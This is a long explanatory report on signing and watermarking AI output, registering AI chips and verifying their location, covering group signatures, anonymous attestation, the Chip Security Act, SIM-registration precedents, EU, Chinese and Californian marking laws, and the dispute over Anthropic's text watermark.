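For decades, many colour laser printers have added a hidden identifying pattern of faint yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, to every page. Manufacturers introduced the marks to ease governments' fears that people would forge banknotes with colour copiers and printers, and they did not tell most customers.

The public learned of the dots in 2004, when PC World reported that Dutch investigators had used them to track counterfeiters who owned a Canon printer. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, collected test pages from volunteers and decoded the pattern from Xerox's DocuColor printers. Its researchers used blue light and a magnifier to see a grid 15 dots wide and eight high, repeated across the page. The grid encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing,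 with extra dots to catch reading errors. In 2018 researchers at the Dresden University of Technology examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers, identified several different patterns, and released a program that hides a page's code by adding more dots.

Few public records show how investigators have used the marks. The US Secret Service said it used them only against counterfeiting. The best-known case outside counterfeiting began in June 2017, when The Intercept, a news site, published scans of a classified American report on Russian hacking. Outsiders read from the dots that someone had printed it at 6:20 on May 9. By then the FBI had arrested Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor. Its affidavit relied on office records, which showed that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer. The dots could have confirmed her identity, but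 the FBI didn't need them to make its case, so their role is less clear than people often suggest.

Printer tracking dots show that a mark meant for one crime ends up on everybody's documents, and that many people can use equipment for years without knowing it marks their work. But tracing someone through the dots takes more work than tracing them through output signatures would. Someone has to obtain a page or a very good scan, enlarge it, decode the serial number, and ask the manufacturer or a shop who bought the printer. A program could check the signatures on millions of public pictures overnight, and a chip register would supply the names.

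### One key for each picture

The most direct protection against linking is to use each key only once, as Google's Pixel 10 phones do. The phone creates a new key for each photograph, gets a certificate for it and uses it to sign only that photograph, so no two photographs share a key. In the example of the 200 posts, the choir poster would no longer lead to the other 199 posts.

When a phone requests a certificate from Google's issuer, its security hardware attests that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure device, without identifying the user. Requiring a login would have created a record connecting names to certificates. Google says its issuer also follows a strict policy against logging internet addresses and similar information that could connect a certificate to a user. The phone can also sign its own timestamps, using a protected clock. Google built this feature for people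 without a signal, but it also means the phone doesn't have to contact a timestamp server about each photograph.

Google says that neither Google nor anyone else could use the credentials to link a user's images. That is hard to reconcile with *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin's March 2026 comparison of ways to hide who signed a file. Paquin gives the Pixel 10 as an example of one-use certificates. He says these certificates stop the public from linking two images, but the issuer can still recognise and trace each certificate.

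The disagreement is partly about what "could" means. Google issues every one of these certificates, so it can recognise them. It can trace one to a phone only if it kept identifying records of the request, and it says it keeps none. The public can't link the photographs because they contain nothing that can be mathematically compared, but all that stops Google is a policy that outsiders have to take on trust. If Google follows the policy, a state that demands records of last year's photographs gets nothing useful. But a state could order Google to begin logging tomorrow, and nothing in the photographs would reveal the change. Paquin's description is the safer one for lawmakers to rely on, because a mandate would give the state more reason to issue such an order.

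Another possibility is to divide the records so that no single organisation has enough to identify anyone. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) describes such a design for cameras, in which the public registry contains only hashes of pictures and rounded timestamps, and no component keeps the identity of the device or photographer. But if the design lets people look up a picture's record later, a server keeps a list of transaction numbers. Someone with access to both that list and the internal records of the service that checks cameras could match the two, and a state with power over both operators could order them to do so.

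One-use certificates also have practical drawbacks. A chip that had to sign video game frames would need a new certificate for every frame. The issuer would gain a great deal of control, since a chip that could not get new certificates would soon be unable to sign anything. An issuer that keeps no records also cannot revoke one dishonest owner's certificates, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It would have to wait for someone to report each forgery, or revoke everyone's certificates, as Nikon did.

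### Signatures that hide the signer from the issuer

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since at least 1991, when David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures. These let any member of a group sign on its behalf. Anyone can confirm that a member signed, but only a designated party, the opener, can find out which one.

Suppose the group is every genuine AI chip, and chip *i* has to sign a file *m*. In a common construction, the chip encrypts its own identity with the opener's public key:

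*C* = Enc(*p*ₒ, *i*)

The encryption includes fresh random numbers, so *C* looks different every time. The chip then adds a zero-knowledge proof, π, which convinces a checker that *C* contains the identity of a chip with a valid membership certificate and that this chip is signing *m*, without revealing anything else. The signature consists of *C* and π. The public can check π to learn only that some genuine chip signed, while the opener can decrypt *C* to learn which one. In stronger versions, the opener must also prove that the decryption is correct. This prevents an official from naming a person whose chip didn't sign the picture, but it doesn't protect an owner whose key was stolen.

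Direct anonymous attestation has no opener (a party who can identify the signer). Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published it in 2004 for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many PCs. The chip identifies itself once, when it joins the group, and receives a certificate for a secret number *f* that the issuer never sees. After that, the chip proves that it has a certificate without showing it, and even the issuer can't tell which chip is signing.

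The scheme also lets its designers choose how much linking to allow. With each signature the chip gives a number *N* = *B*ᶠ, calculated so that nobody can feasibly work out *f* from *N*. If *B* is random each time, the values of *N* appear unrelated. If a website requires every chip to use a *B* derived from the website's name, each chip always produces the same *N* there and a different one elsewhere. The website could then block a persistent forger's chip without learning who owned it, and couldn't use *N* to match its users with another website's. But two accounts on the same website would be linkable, so the satirist would be safe only if she kept her real-name account on a different website.

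Removing the opener makes stolen keys more dangerous. A forger with a key extracted from one chip could sign any number of pictures, and nobody could tell them from honest people's. If the stolen secret *f* becomes public, checkers can test each signature against it and reject those that match. Intel's variant, Enhanced Privacy ID, could also block a forger whose stolen secret had not become public. The issuer published a list of bad signatures, and each chip had to prove that it had made none of them. This excludes the forger without identifying anyone, but if the list has 10,000 signatures, a chip must produce 10,000 extra proofs every time it signs. Intel used the variant for years in its server and PC processors, and retired the service that relied on it in 2025.

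BBS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, let the owner control what a certificate discloses. The issuer signs a list of facts about the chip, such as its maker, model, region, software version and serial number. For each picture, the chip produces a fresh proof that it has a signed list, and reveals only the facts the owner selects. If it reveals only that it is a genuine AI chip, the picture could have come from any of the 1,000,000 chips in the earlier illustration. If a law requires it to reveal the region, software version and hour, the picture could again have come from only 100 chips, however good the cryptography.

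The last method works with the certificates that devices already have. The device signs the file as usual, and a program then replaces the signature and certificate with a zero-knowledge proof that they were valid, which removes the serial number and public key. A viewer can still confirm that nobody has changed the file since, that the certificate was valid when the program ran, and that it came from a trusted issuer. A newsroom could do this to a video from a confidential source before publishing it.

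Paquin compares these last two methods with one-use certificates and with certificates that people make for themselves:

| Method | Can the public link two files? | Can the issuer link them? | Does it work with C2PA today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate, used repeatedly | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
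| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly |

The only methods that protect a person from the issuer are ones that C2PA doesn't yet fully support. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but current checking software cannot read the results without modification. Standards bodies are still working on BBS. C2PA also requires an ordinary signature on every credential, and Paquin warns that adding an anonymous identity statement beside it achieves little, because the issuer can still recognise the ordinary certificate.

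A mandate could easily repeat that mistake. If it made removing a chip's original signature an offence, as a law against forgery naturally might, the newsroom would commit that offence by replacing its source's certificate with an anonymous proof. The law would have to distinguish between destroying a signature and replacing it with a proof that reveals less.

Even the best of these schemes hides only what the signature would have revealed, so the satirist's internet address, her account's recovery email or the reflection of her kitchen in a photograph could still identify her.

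### Who could undo the anonymity

Suppose a man fakes a grandson's voice to get money from the grandmother, and his chip signs the recording anonymously, so that nobody can trace the signature to him. Her phone could still warn her that AI made the recording, which might well prevent the fraud. But if she sends the money anyway, the police can't identify him from the signature. They would need somebody who can undo the anonymity, and that person could also identify a satirist who uses such a chip. A signature shows only that a genuine chip made the file. Whether the file is a crime or a joke depends on facts that aren't available to the chip, so no cryptographic design can make only the guilty person's signature traceable.

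A legislature could decide that nobody should have the power to trace people through signatures. One of Paquin's examples is a news agency that wants to prove that one of its photographers took a picture without being able to tell which one, so that no government can force it to say. A mandate that followed this example would use signatures only to mark AI output. The police would still have the payment, the phone records and the fraudster's accounts. They would lose the cases in which the signature was the only lead, but these would mostly involve careless criminals, since a careful one can use an old card or modified software.

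If the chip's manufacturer or another private issuer had the power, it could refuse vague or excessive requests, and might have commercial reasons to do so. But it would have to obey valid orders in every country where it does business. A minister who wanted to identify a satirist might not even need a court order if he could threaten to ban the company's chips. A company that sold chips in 100 countries would have to decide which governments' requests to honour, and its customers would have little say.

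A government agency would be quicker, which matters if someone is using a cloned voice in a kidnapping. But the same agency would investigate, decide whether the investigation justified opening a signature, and open it. In the satirist's case, the agency might answer to the minister she mocked. Requiring a judge's approval would help where judges are independent, but officials could ignore that requirement unless the agency were technically unable to open a signature without the approval.

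Several parties can instead each hold a share of the opening key, so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate to use it. If each had a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request, and each decided independently, the chance that at least three would agree is just under 1 per cent. But if all five are in one country and its parliament passes a law ordering them to cooperate, their decisions are no longer independent and the split offers no protection. Putting some of them abroad makes such an order harder to enforce, but it also gives foreign institutions a veto over domestic criminal investigations, which many governments would refuse to accept.

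Whoever has the power to open signatures can use it on past pictures as well as future ones, because the encrypted identity *C* is attached to every public picture and anyone can store it. A government elected ten years from now could open signatures that people made under a government they trusted. If the opening key leaked, or a quantum computer broke the encryption, strangers could identify the makers of every picture they had saved. The issuer could not undo this exposure the way it can revoke a stolen signing key.

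Designers could limit this by changing the opening key every month and destroying each key after a year. The police would have a year to trace the voice on the grandmother's phone, and after that nobody could, as long as the encryption remained secure. The satirist would have to trust that every party had destroyed its share of the key, because none of them could prove it.

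## What a register of AI chips records and who could use it

The chip register would let an official connect a signed picture to a name. A basic register has an entry for each chip that records its identity (a serial number or a public key), its owner, where the owner keeps it, and its history of transfers. The transfers are the hardest part to keep accurate. If the satirist bought her graphics card second-hand and the seller never reported the sale, an official would trace her picture of the minister to the seller.

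The chip's maker, a government agency or an international body could keep the register. The maker assigns the serial numbers and knows the first buyer, but it soon loses track of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it. A government agency can order all these companies to report each sale. Unlike the maker, it can also compare the entries with tax and police files. An international body enforcing a treaty to limit AI would need a register to know roughly how many chips each country has. It would have no police force and little interest in private individuals, but governments would have to tell it where their armed forces keep their chips.

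A register does not show what anyone is doing with a chip. Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips and rents them to a firm that is secretly a front for a Chinese laboratory. The register correctly lists the data-centre company, and location verification correctly places the chips in Malaysia. To find the laboratory, someone has to investigate the tenant. Customer checks are meant to do this by having a cloud firm ask who is renting its chips and who is behind them. Usage monitoring would show what the tenant was computing, such as a large training run. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that tracking a chip to Singapore does not show whether it is serving an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

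The US Commerce Department is tackling rented chips separately. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes rules from November 2026 that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rules aim to stop companies from evading export controls by using data centres in third countries. An American supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest firms that had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements.

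### Timing a chip's reply

The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. As in remote attestation, a trusted server, this time at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number to sign and return. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be at most

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back. A reply within 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.00001 ÷ 2 = 1.5 km.

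A server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply, but other delays make the estimate less precise. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip at the end of 100 km of cable needs at least one millisecond to answer. If its reply takes four, the other three could come from busy network equipment, a busy chip, or another 300 km of cable, and the timing alone doesn't show which. Each millisecond of unexplained delay therefore adds about 100 km of uncertainty. Signing can also add delay, and the nine-millisecond spread in the *Laminator* hardware's attestation times would add about 900 km of uncertainty, so designers have to keep slow cryptography out of the timed part of the exchange.

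When a server times a chip's reply to estimate its distance, delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would need at least 26 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return through fibre. A reply in five milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore considers timing precise enough for export control and harder to fool than GPS, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry.

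CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to find a person, or even to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, enough for a large city and its suburbs. If the satirist's card had to answer such checks, the address in the register would reveal her street even though the checks could not locate her that precisely.

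The method also depends on the chip's secret key staying in the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it in a cheap computer near the server, which then answers on time while the chip works in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. This might work well in data centres, but on a home computer it would create a new privacy problem, because the owner couldn't change the chip's quirks the way they could replace a key.

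### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would allow a government register and require location checks or something similar for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced a companion bill a week later (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The Senate text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip sent abroad.

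On March 26, 2026, the foreign affairs committee of the US House of Representatives voted 42–0 to approve a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act. It extended the deadline to a year and let Commerce choose from several kinds of check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that inspections need only be "periodic". An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out of a data centre beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

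The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in the US House of Representatives in June, as an addition to the annual defence bill, lists the permitted mechanisms:

- on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company or another firm that Commerce considers reliable
- timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware
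- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company, and could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too much. The June text is looser than the committee's March version in at least one respect, because it allows Commerce to make companies report chips that fail a check but no longer requires it to.

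The register is optional in both texts. Under the June text, Commerce could require anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards exported chips to supply information for it. The text sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep that information and has no rule on police access. But it applies the confidentiality provisions of the 2018 export-control law, which mainly protect business information from public disclosure.

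Supporters describe a more modest system. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also notes that timing software would not show what a chip was computing, and that Nvidia already collects more revealing data, such as temperature and power use. This fairly describes how the timed checks could work, but it leaves out the optional government record, which could cover every exported chip whether or not anyone suspected a crime.

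The group also says that the act explicitly forbids kill switches, which isn't quite accurate. The May 2025 version had no clause about them. It required a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and directed Commerce to require any additional mechanism that it judged appropriate. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that this would in effect make manufacturers install a kill switch. The June 2026 version drops the phrase "modify the functionality" and adds that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. That wording doesn't necessarily forbid the Secretary from requiring one, as an explicit ban would. A future Secretary who wanted a kill switch could cite the power to require "enhanced"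 mechanisms, and a court would have to decide whether that power covers kill switches.

The chip industry's main public objection was that tracking might not work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on one supporter's memory of private talks. Nvidia's later decision to make foreign cloud firms install Fleet Intelligence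 fits his account. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date, and TechRadar reports that it has not disclosed any penalties for firms that refuse.

The security objection is stronger. American hospitals, government offices and military contractors receive the same chips, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker who learned to exploit the tracking mechanism abroad might use it to locate or disable sensitive computers in the United States. The June text's exemption for chips inside the United States reduces this risk only if manufacturers ship those chips without the mechanism or let their owners turn it off.

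People who spoke to Eastland said the act changed only minimally before it was added to the final defence bill. Congress had not released the final wording by December 4, so the June version is the best guide to the act but may differ from what becomes law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, which makes attaching other measures to it a reliable way to pass them. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises this route for inhibiting debate on the act.

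### How much smuggling it could catch

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. These totals are uncertain because they depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise says the undetected share might be 50 or 90 per cent. If investigators have found 10,000 chips, the total would be 20,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

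In *Tracking AI Chips*, which CSET published in October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the possible remedies: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. In their view, a useful method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them.

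That is a strong result for timing, but only relative to inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He sees it as a way to make smuggling more expensive and produce leads for inspectors to follow up. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, as it would if the chip broke or the data centre lost its connection.

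Commerce Department staff would have to work out which failed checks had innocent causes. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more full-time staff at Commerce, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If companies had to check a million exported chips every month and 1 per cent of the checks failed for innocent reasons, Commerce would get 10,000 false alarms a month, or 1,000 for each new employee. Many would come in batches from the same building and could be reviewed together, but the staff would still depend heavily on exporters to explain them.

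The budget office also expects that a new duty to supply information would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a duty as expensive. The estimate leaves out the security mechanisms themselves, because exporters of these chips already need a licence and the budget office does not count new conditions on a licence as a mandate. It therefore gives little indication of what chip companies and their customers would pay.

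### Could a smuggling register become a police register?

The Chip Security Act would record companies and data centres abroad, not individuals who own a graphics card. The fear is that a later government would expand the register. It might add smaller chips to catch people who wire gaming cards together, then let agencies match the entries with other records, and finally let the police search the result. Each change could respond to a real crime and seem minor at the time.

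People who support tighter controls are already proposing to use chip tracking for more than catching smugglers. Rehman wants the government's record of exported chips to be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. His earlier talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) covered similar ideas, including time-limited licences for chips and international cooperation on licensing them. Neither proposal is about household computers.

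No chip register has existed long enough to show whether it would spread in this way. The nearest precedent is the registration of SIM cards, which connect phones to a network. More than 150 governments require buyers to show identification, usually to help the police catch extortionists, kidnappers and terrorists.

There is little evidence that SIM registration reduces crime. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reviewed the subject in 2013 and 2016 and found no empirical evidence that it does. Its members have to pay for registration, so it has a reason to be sceptical, but governments have not produced convincing evidence to the contrary. Criminals can use stolen identities, foreign cards, or cards that someone else registered for a small payment. In the Philippines, which made registration compulsory in 2022, investigators told senators the following year that they had registered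 a SIM card using a picture of a monkey. A chip register that covered homes would have the same weakness, because a forger could pay a student to buy a graphics card.

A register can return after it is abolished. Mexico has tried to register phone users three times. It began collecting their names and identity numbers in 2009, and within about a year people were reportedly selling the data in a Mexico City street market. The government concluded that the scheme had not helped to prevent or prosecute the crimes it was meant to combat, and repealed it three years after it began. In 2021 Congress passed a new version that would also have collected biometric data, such as fingerprints. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2022, but in January 2026 Mexico again began requiring people to link their phone lines to their identities.

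Mexico's second attempt also shows that a register can come to demand more information about each person. Pakistan did something similar after the massacre at a Peshawar school in December 2014, when it required owners of existing SIM cards to verify them with their fingerprints. Critics of chip registers predict a somewhat different kind of growth, in which a register of companies turns into one of individuals. SIM registration can't show that this will happen, because it covered ordinary people from the start.

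In 2024 Pakistan's tax authority used the register to enforce income tax. It listed 506,671 people who had not filed returns and ordered phone companies to block their SIM cards, which the companies began doing in batches. The government had justified the register as a defence against terrorism, but it could also be used to collect tax because it linked people to their phone lines and the companies could cut those lines off. A full mandate would let the government link chips to people and shut the chips down. An authority could use these powers against people who owed taxes or fines without any change to the chips' design.

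Combining records can also reveal what neither shows alone. TechSpot's *License plate readers can now track your phone too* (2026), a guest opinion piece, describes number-plate cameras that also track phones, which can turn a record of cars into a record of the people in them. A chip register would be similarly revealing if an agency combined it with cloud companies' lists of who rents the chips.

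SIM card registers were intended from the start to help the police. Germany lets the police and other agencies search phone companies' subscriber records through an automated system, without a court order and without the companies finding out about individual searches. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the German rules by six votes to one, partly because the stored data were limited to basic details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. A court that takes privacy seriously may well accept a basic chip register too. But the same details would reveal much more about a person if every picture they made carried a signature that led to their entry in the register.

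Even a register that nobody misuses can leak. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, including national identity numbers. A leaked register of data-centre chips would show thieves and hostile armies where the most valuable computers are. The CAIS Action Fund's figures imply a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 for each smuggled chip. A leaked register of home graphics cards would expose the names and addresses of millions of people, and anyone who had saved a picture signed by one of those cards could look up who made it.

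Phone registration gives supporters of a chip register a better precedent. In 2018 and 2019, Pakistan introduced a system that blocks phones from its networks unless their owners have registered them and paid import duty. Its telecoms regulator reported that legal imports rose from 17.2 million phones in 2018 to 28 million in 2019, and credited the system. Other things may have contributed, but a register seems able to reduce smuggling when unregistered devices are useless. Phones have to connect to a network, which can check their numbers each time, but an AI chip can work for months without contacting anyone. A chip register would therefore have the same effect only with an off-switch or frequent inspections.

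### When a narrow register stops being narrow

Supporters of a chip register can answer most of these fears by limiting it to high-end data-centre AI chips, which O'Gara and colleagues estimate are a tiny share of all chips. Such a register would exclude household devices, and the owners it listed would mostly be cloud providers, AI developers, universities and governments. A leak could still do harm, but it would not reveal who made a particular image, such as a drawing of a minister as an infant.

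This holds only as long as the definition keeps home computers out, and a definition based on performance alone already fails to do so. The American export rules of October 2023 gave each chip a score, its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. They controlled chips with a score of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

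330 × 16 = 5,280

The export rules covered the RTX 4090, a card that many people had at home, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. The original Chip Security Act defined its chips by export class and did not exempt consumer products, so it would have covered exported RTX 4090s. A domestic register with the same definition would have included gamers from the start.

Raising the threshold would keep private buyers off the register only for a time. The H100, a data-centre chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers, scores about 15,800. The RTX 4090's successor, which went on sale in early 2025, scores about 6,700. If gaming cards kept improving at the rate they did from the RTX 4090 to its successor, they would pass the H100 in the early 2030s, and even a threshold set at the H100's level would start to include private buyers. A legislature could raise the threshold every few years,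 but officials who had come to rely on the register would have little reason to ask for that.

The June 2026 text avoids this problem by leaving out chips not meant for data centres, however fast they are. But companies replace their data-centre chips after a few years, and hobbyists buy the old ones cheaply to run AI models at home. A register that tracks each chip through every sale would eventually include some of these home users. To prevent that, the law could require a chip to be removed from the register when its owner retires it from a data centre, or limit the register to owners with more than a certain number of chips.

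If the register covered only owners of 50 or more chips, it would exclude nearly every private person, since 50 chips would cost $1.8 million at the $36,000 each implied by the low end of the smuggling estimate. But smugglers could avoid the register by buying 49 at a time. Commerce could respond by requiring sellers to report buyers who seem to be splitting their orders, much as banks report customers who split up cash deposits. Some small businesses and hobbyists would then come under suspicion, but the government would not need a file on everyone who owned a chip.

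## Whether a duty to sign AI output violates freedom of speech

Keeping private people off the chip register would not settle whether a government may make their chips sign what they create. No court has ruled on such a duty, but rulings on unsigned leaflets, websites required to check their users' identities and parody videos required to carry labels suggest how a challenge would go. Much would depend on what the signature reveals. Governments that require marks on AI output, or are considering it, have made different choices about what those marks reveal.

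### What marking laws require now

| Law | Does the mark identify the tool? | Does it identify the user? | Does the duty reach hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not necessarily; it has to show that AI made or altered the content | No | No |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, by the provider's name or code | No, but providers keep logs | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | Yes, by provider, system and version | No | Yes, new cameras, phones and recorders from 2028 |
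| US AI Labeling Act (a bill) | Yes, by system and version | Not required, but not forbidden | Only devices made to remove labels deceptively |

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, the Hungarian news site Infostart reported. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Under a separate duty, businesses that use AI must put visible labels on deepfakes and on some texts about matters of public interest.

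In its July guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) says that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. But it says identities should be disclosed in two other cases. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking or writing emails for someone, should disclose whom they are acting for. A publisher who wants to leave the AI label off an article about public affairs must have someone review it and take editorial responsibility, and should publish the contact details of the person, company or office responsible.

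The guidelines also exempt spellchecking, translation, transcription, computer code, single words and, in some circumstances, video games from marking. Most of these exemptions depend on the content's type or purpose, which a chip cannot determine.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the technical details. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), it calls for signed and time-stamped metadata, and for watermarks in text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Keeping logs of output is optional. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, quotes the code as encouraging companies to add further metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". Each company signs with its own key, so all its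 customers' files can carry the same signature.

China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, require a hidden label in each file with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, according to the unofficial translation published as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Some content also needs a visible label. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Conventus Law notes that earlier rules already required AI services to keep logs more generally. Those rules also required them to verify their users' real identities. An official who finds a suspicious file can therefore give its reference number to the provider and may learn the user's name, even though the label doesn't include it.

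California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Large AI providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that includes the company, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. That identifier could work like China's reference number if the company kept a record of who received which file. From January 2027, sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer one that omits the disclosure, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The image model the satirist downloads might then mark her pictures, even though her graphics card has not changed.

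The act applies to hardware from 2028, but to devices that make real recordings rather than AI output. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* requires new capture devices to offer an option, on by default, to record the manufacturer, the device's name and version number, and the time. Mayer Brown (2025) lists phones, cameras and voice recorders among the devices covered. The required record includes the device's model but not its serial number or owner, and the industry group TechNet (2025) says users can opt out. TechNet still opposed the duty as commercially impractical and likely to raise prices with little demonstrated benefit.

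Small changes in a law's wording could allow signatures to identify individual users. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the Californian bill defined a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. Under that definition, a company could sign millions of users' files in its own name, but each file could also be signed in the user's name.

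Congress has not yet passed a national rule. Three senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) in June. It would require a visible label and a hidden record of the system, its version, the time and "any other relevant information". The record need not include personal information about the user, but the bill does not ban including it. The bill covers audio, video and images, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). It would also ban products, including devices and components, made for removing labels in order to deceive people, and would let courts order their destruction. Washington State will require large providers to include origin data in images, video and audio from February 2027, according to Mondaq.

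### The dispute over Anthropic's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would watermark its new models' text worldwide and attach Content Credentials to the files they produce. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark relies on a secret key and affects only choices between words that would work equally well.

Anthropic cited European law as its reason and said it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It also said that nothing in the watermark could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation.

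People still objected to the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press officer who used Claude only to tidy or translate a human draft could have the document marked as AI-generated. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argued that the mark shows only whether AI was used, not how, and gives people who dislike AI a way to accuse careful writers of cheating. Masnick also considered the deepfake threat overblown and said Anthropic went further than the EU requires.

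Masnick is right about translation. The Commission's guidelines exempt it, but Anthropic marks translations because Claude chooses every word. The complaint is weaker for proofreading, because the detector usually can't pick up a handful of corrected words. Masnick also suspects that Anthropic could have confined the mark to Europe. It could presumably have switched the watermark off for American accounts, but text crosses borders easily, and the guidelines cover foreign businesses that expect Europeans to see what they make with AI.

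A writer accused of using AI can't easily check the accusation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, media and universities, and for some businesses. Anthropic plans to widen access, but for now a student whose university finds a watermark in her essay may have to take the result on trust.

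The Blaze's *It's getting harder to prove you're human* (2026), an opinion article in a conservative American outlet, objected that the EU had imposed a feature on Americans who never asked for it. It also noted that researchers have built watermarks that can carry a user's ID. Anthropic's watermark doesn't, but a company could switch to one that does by changing only its software, and readers would see no difference in the text.

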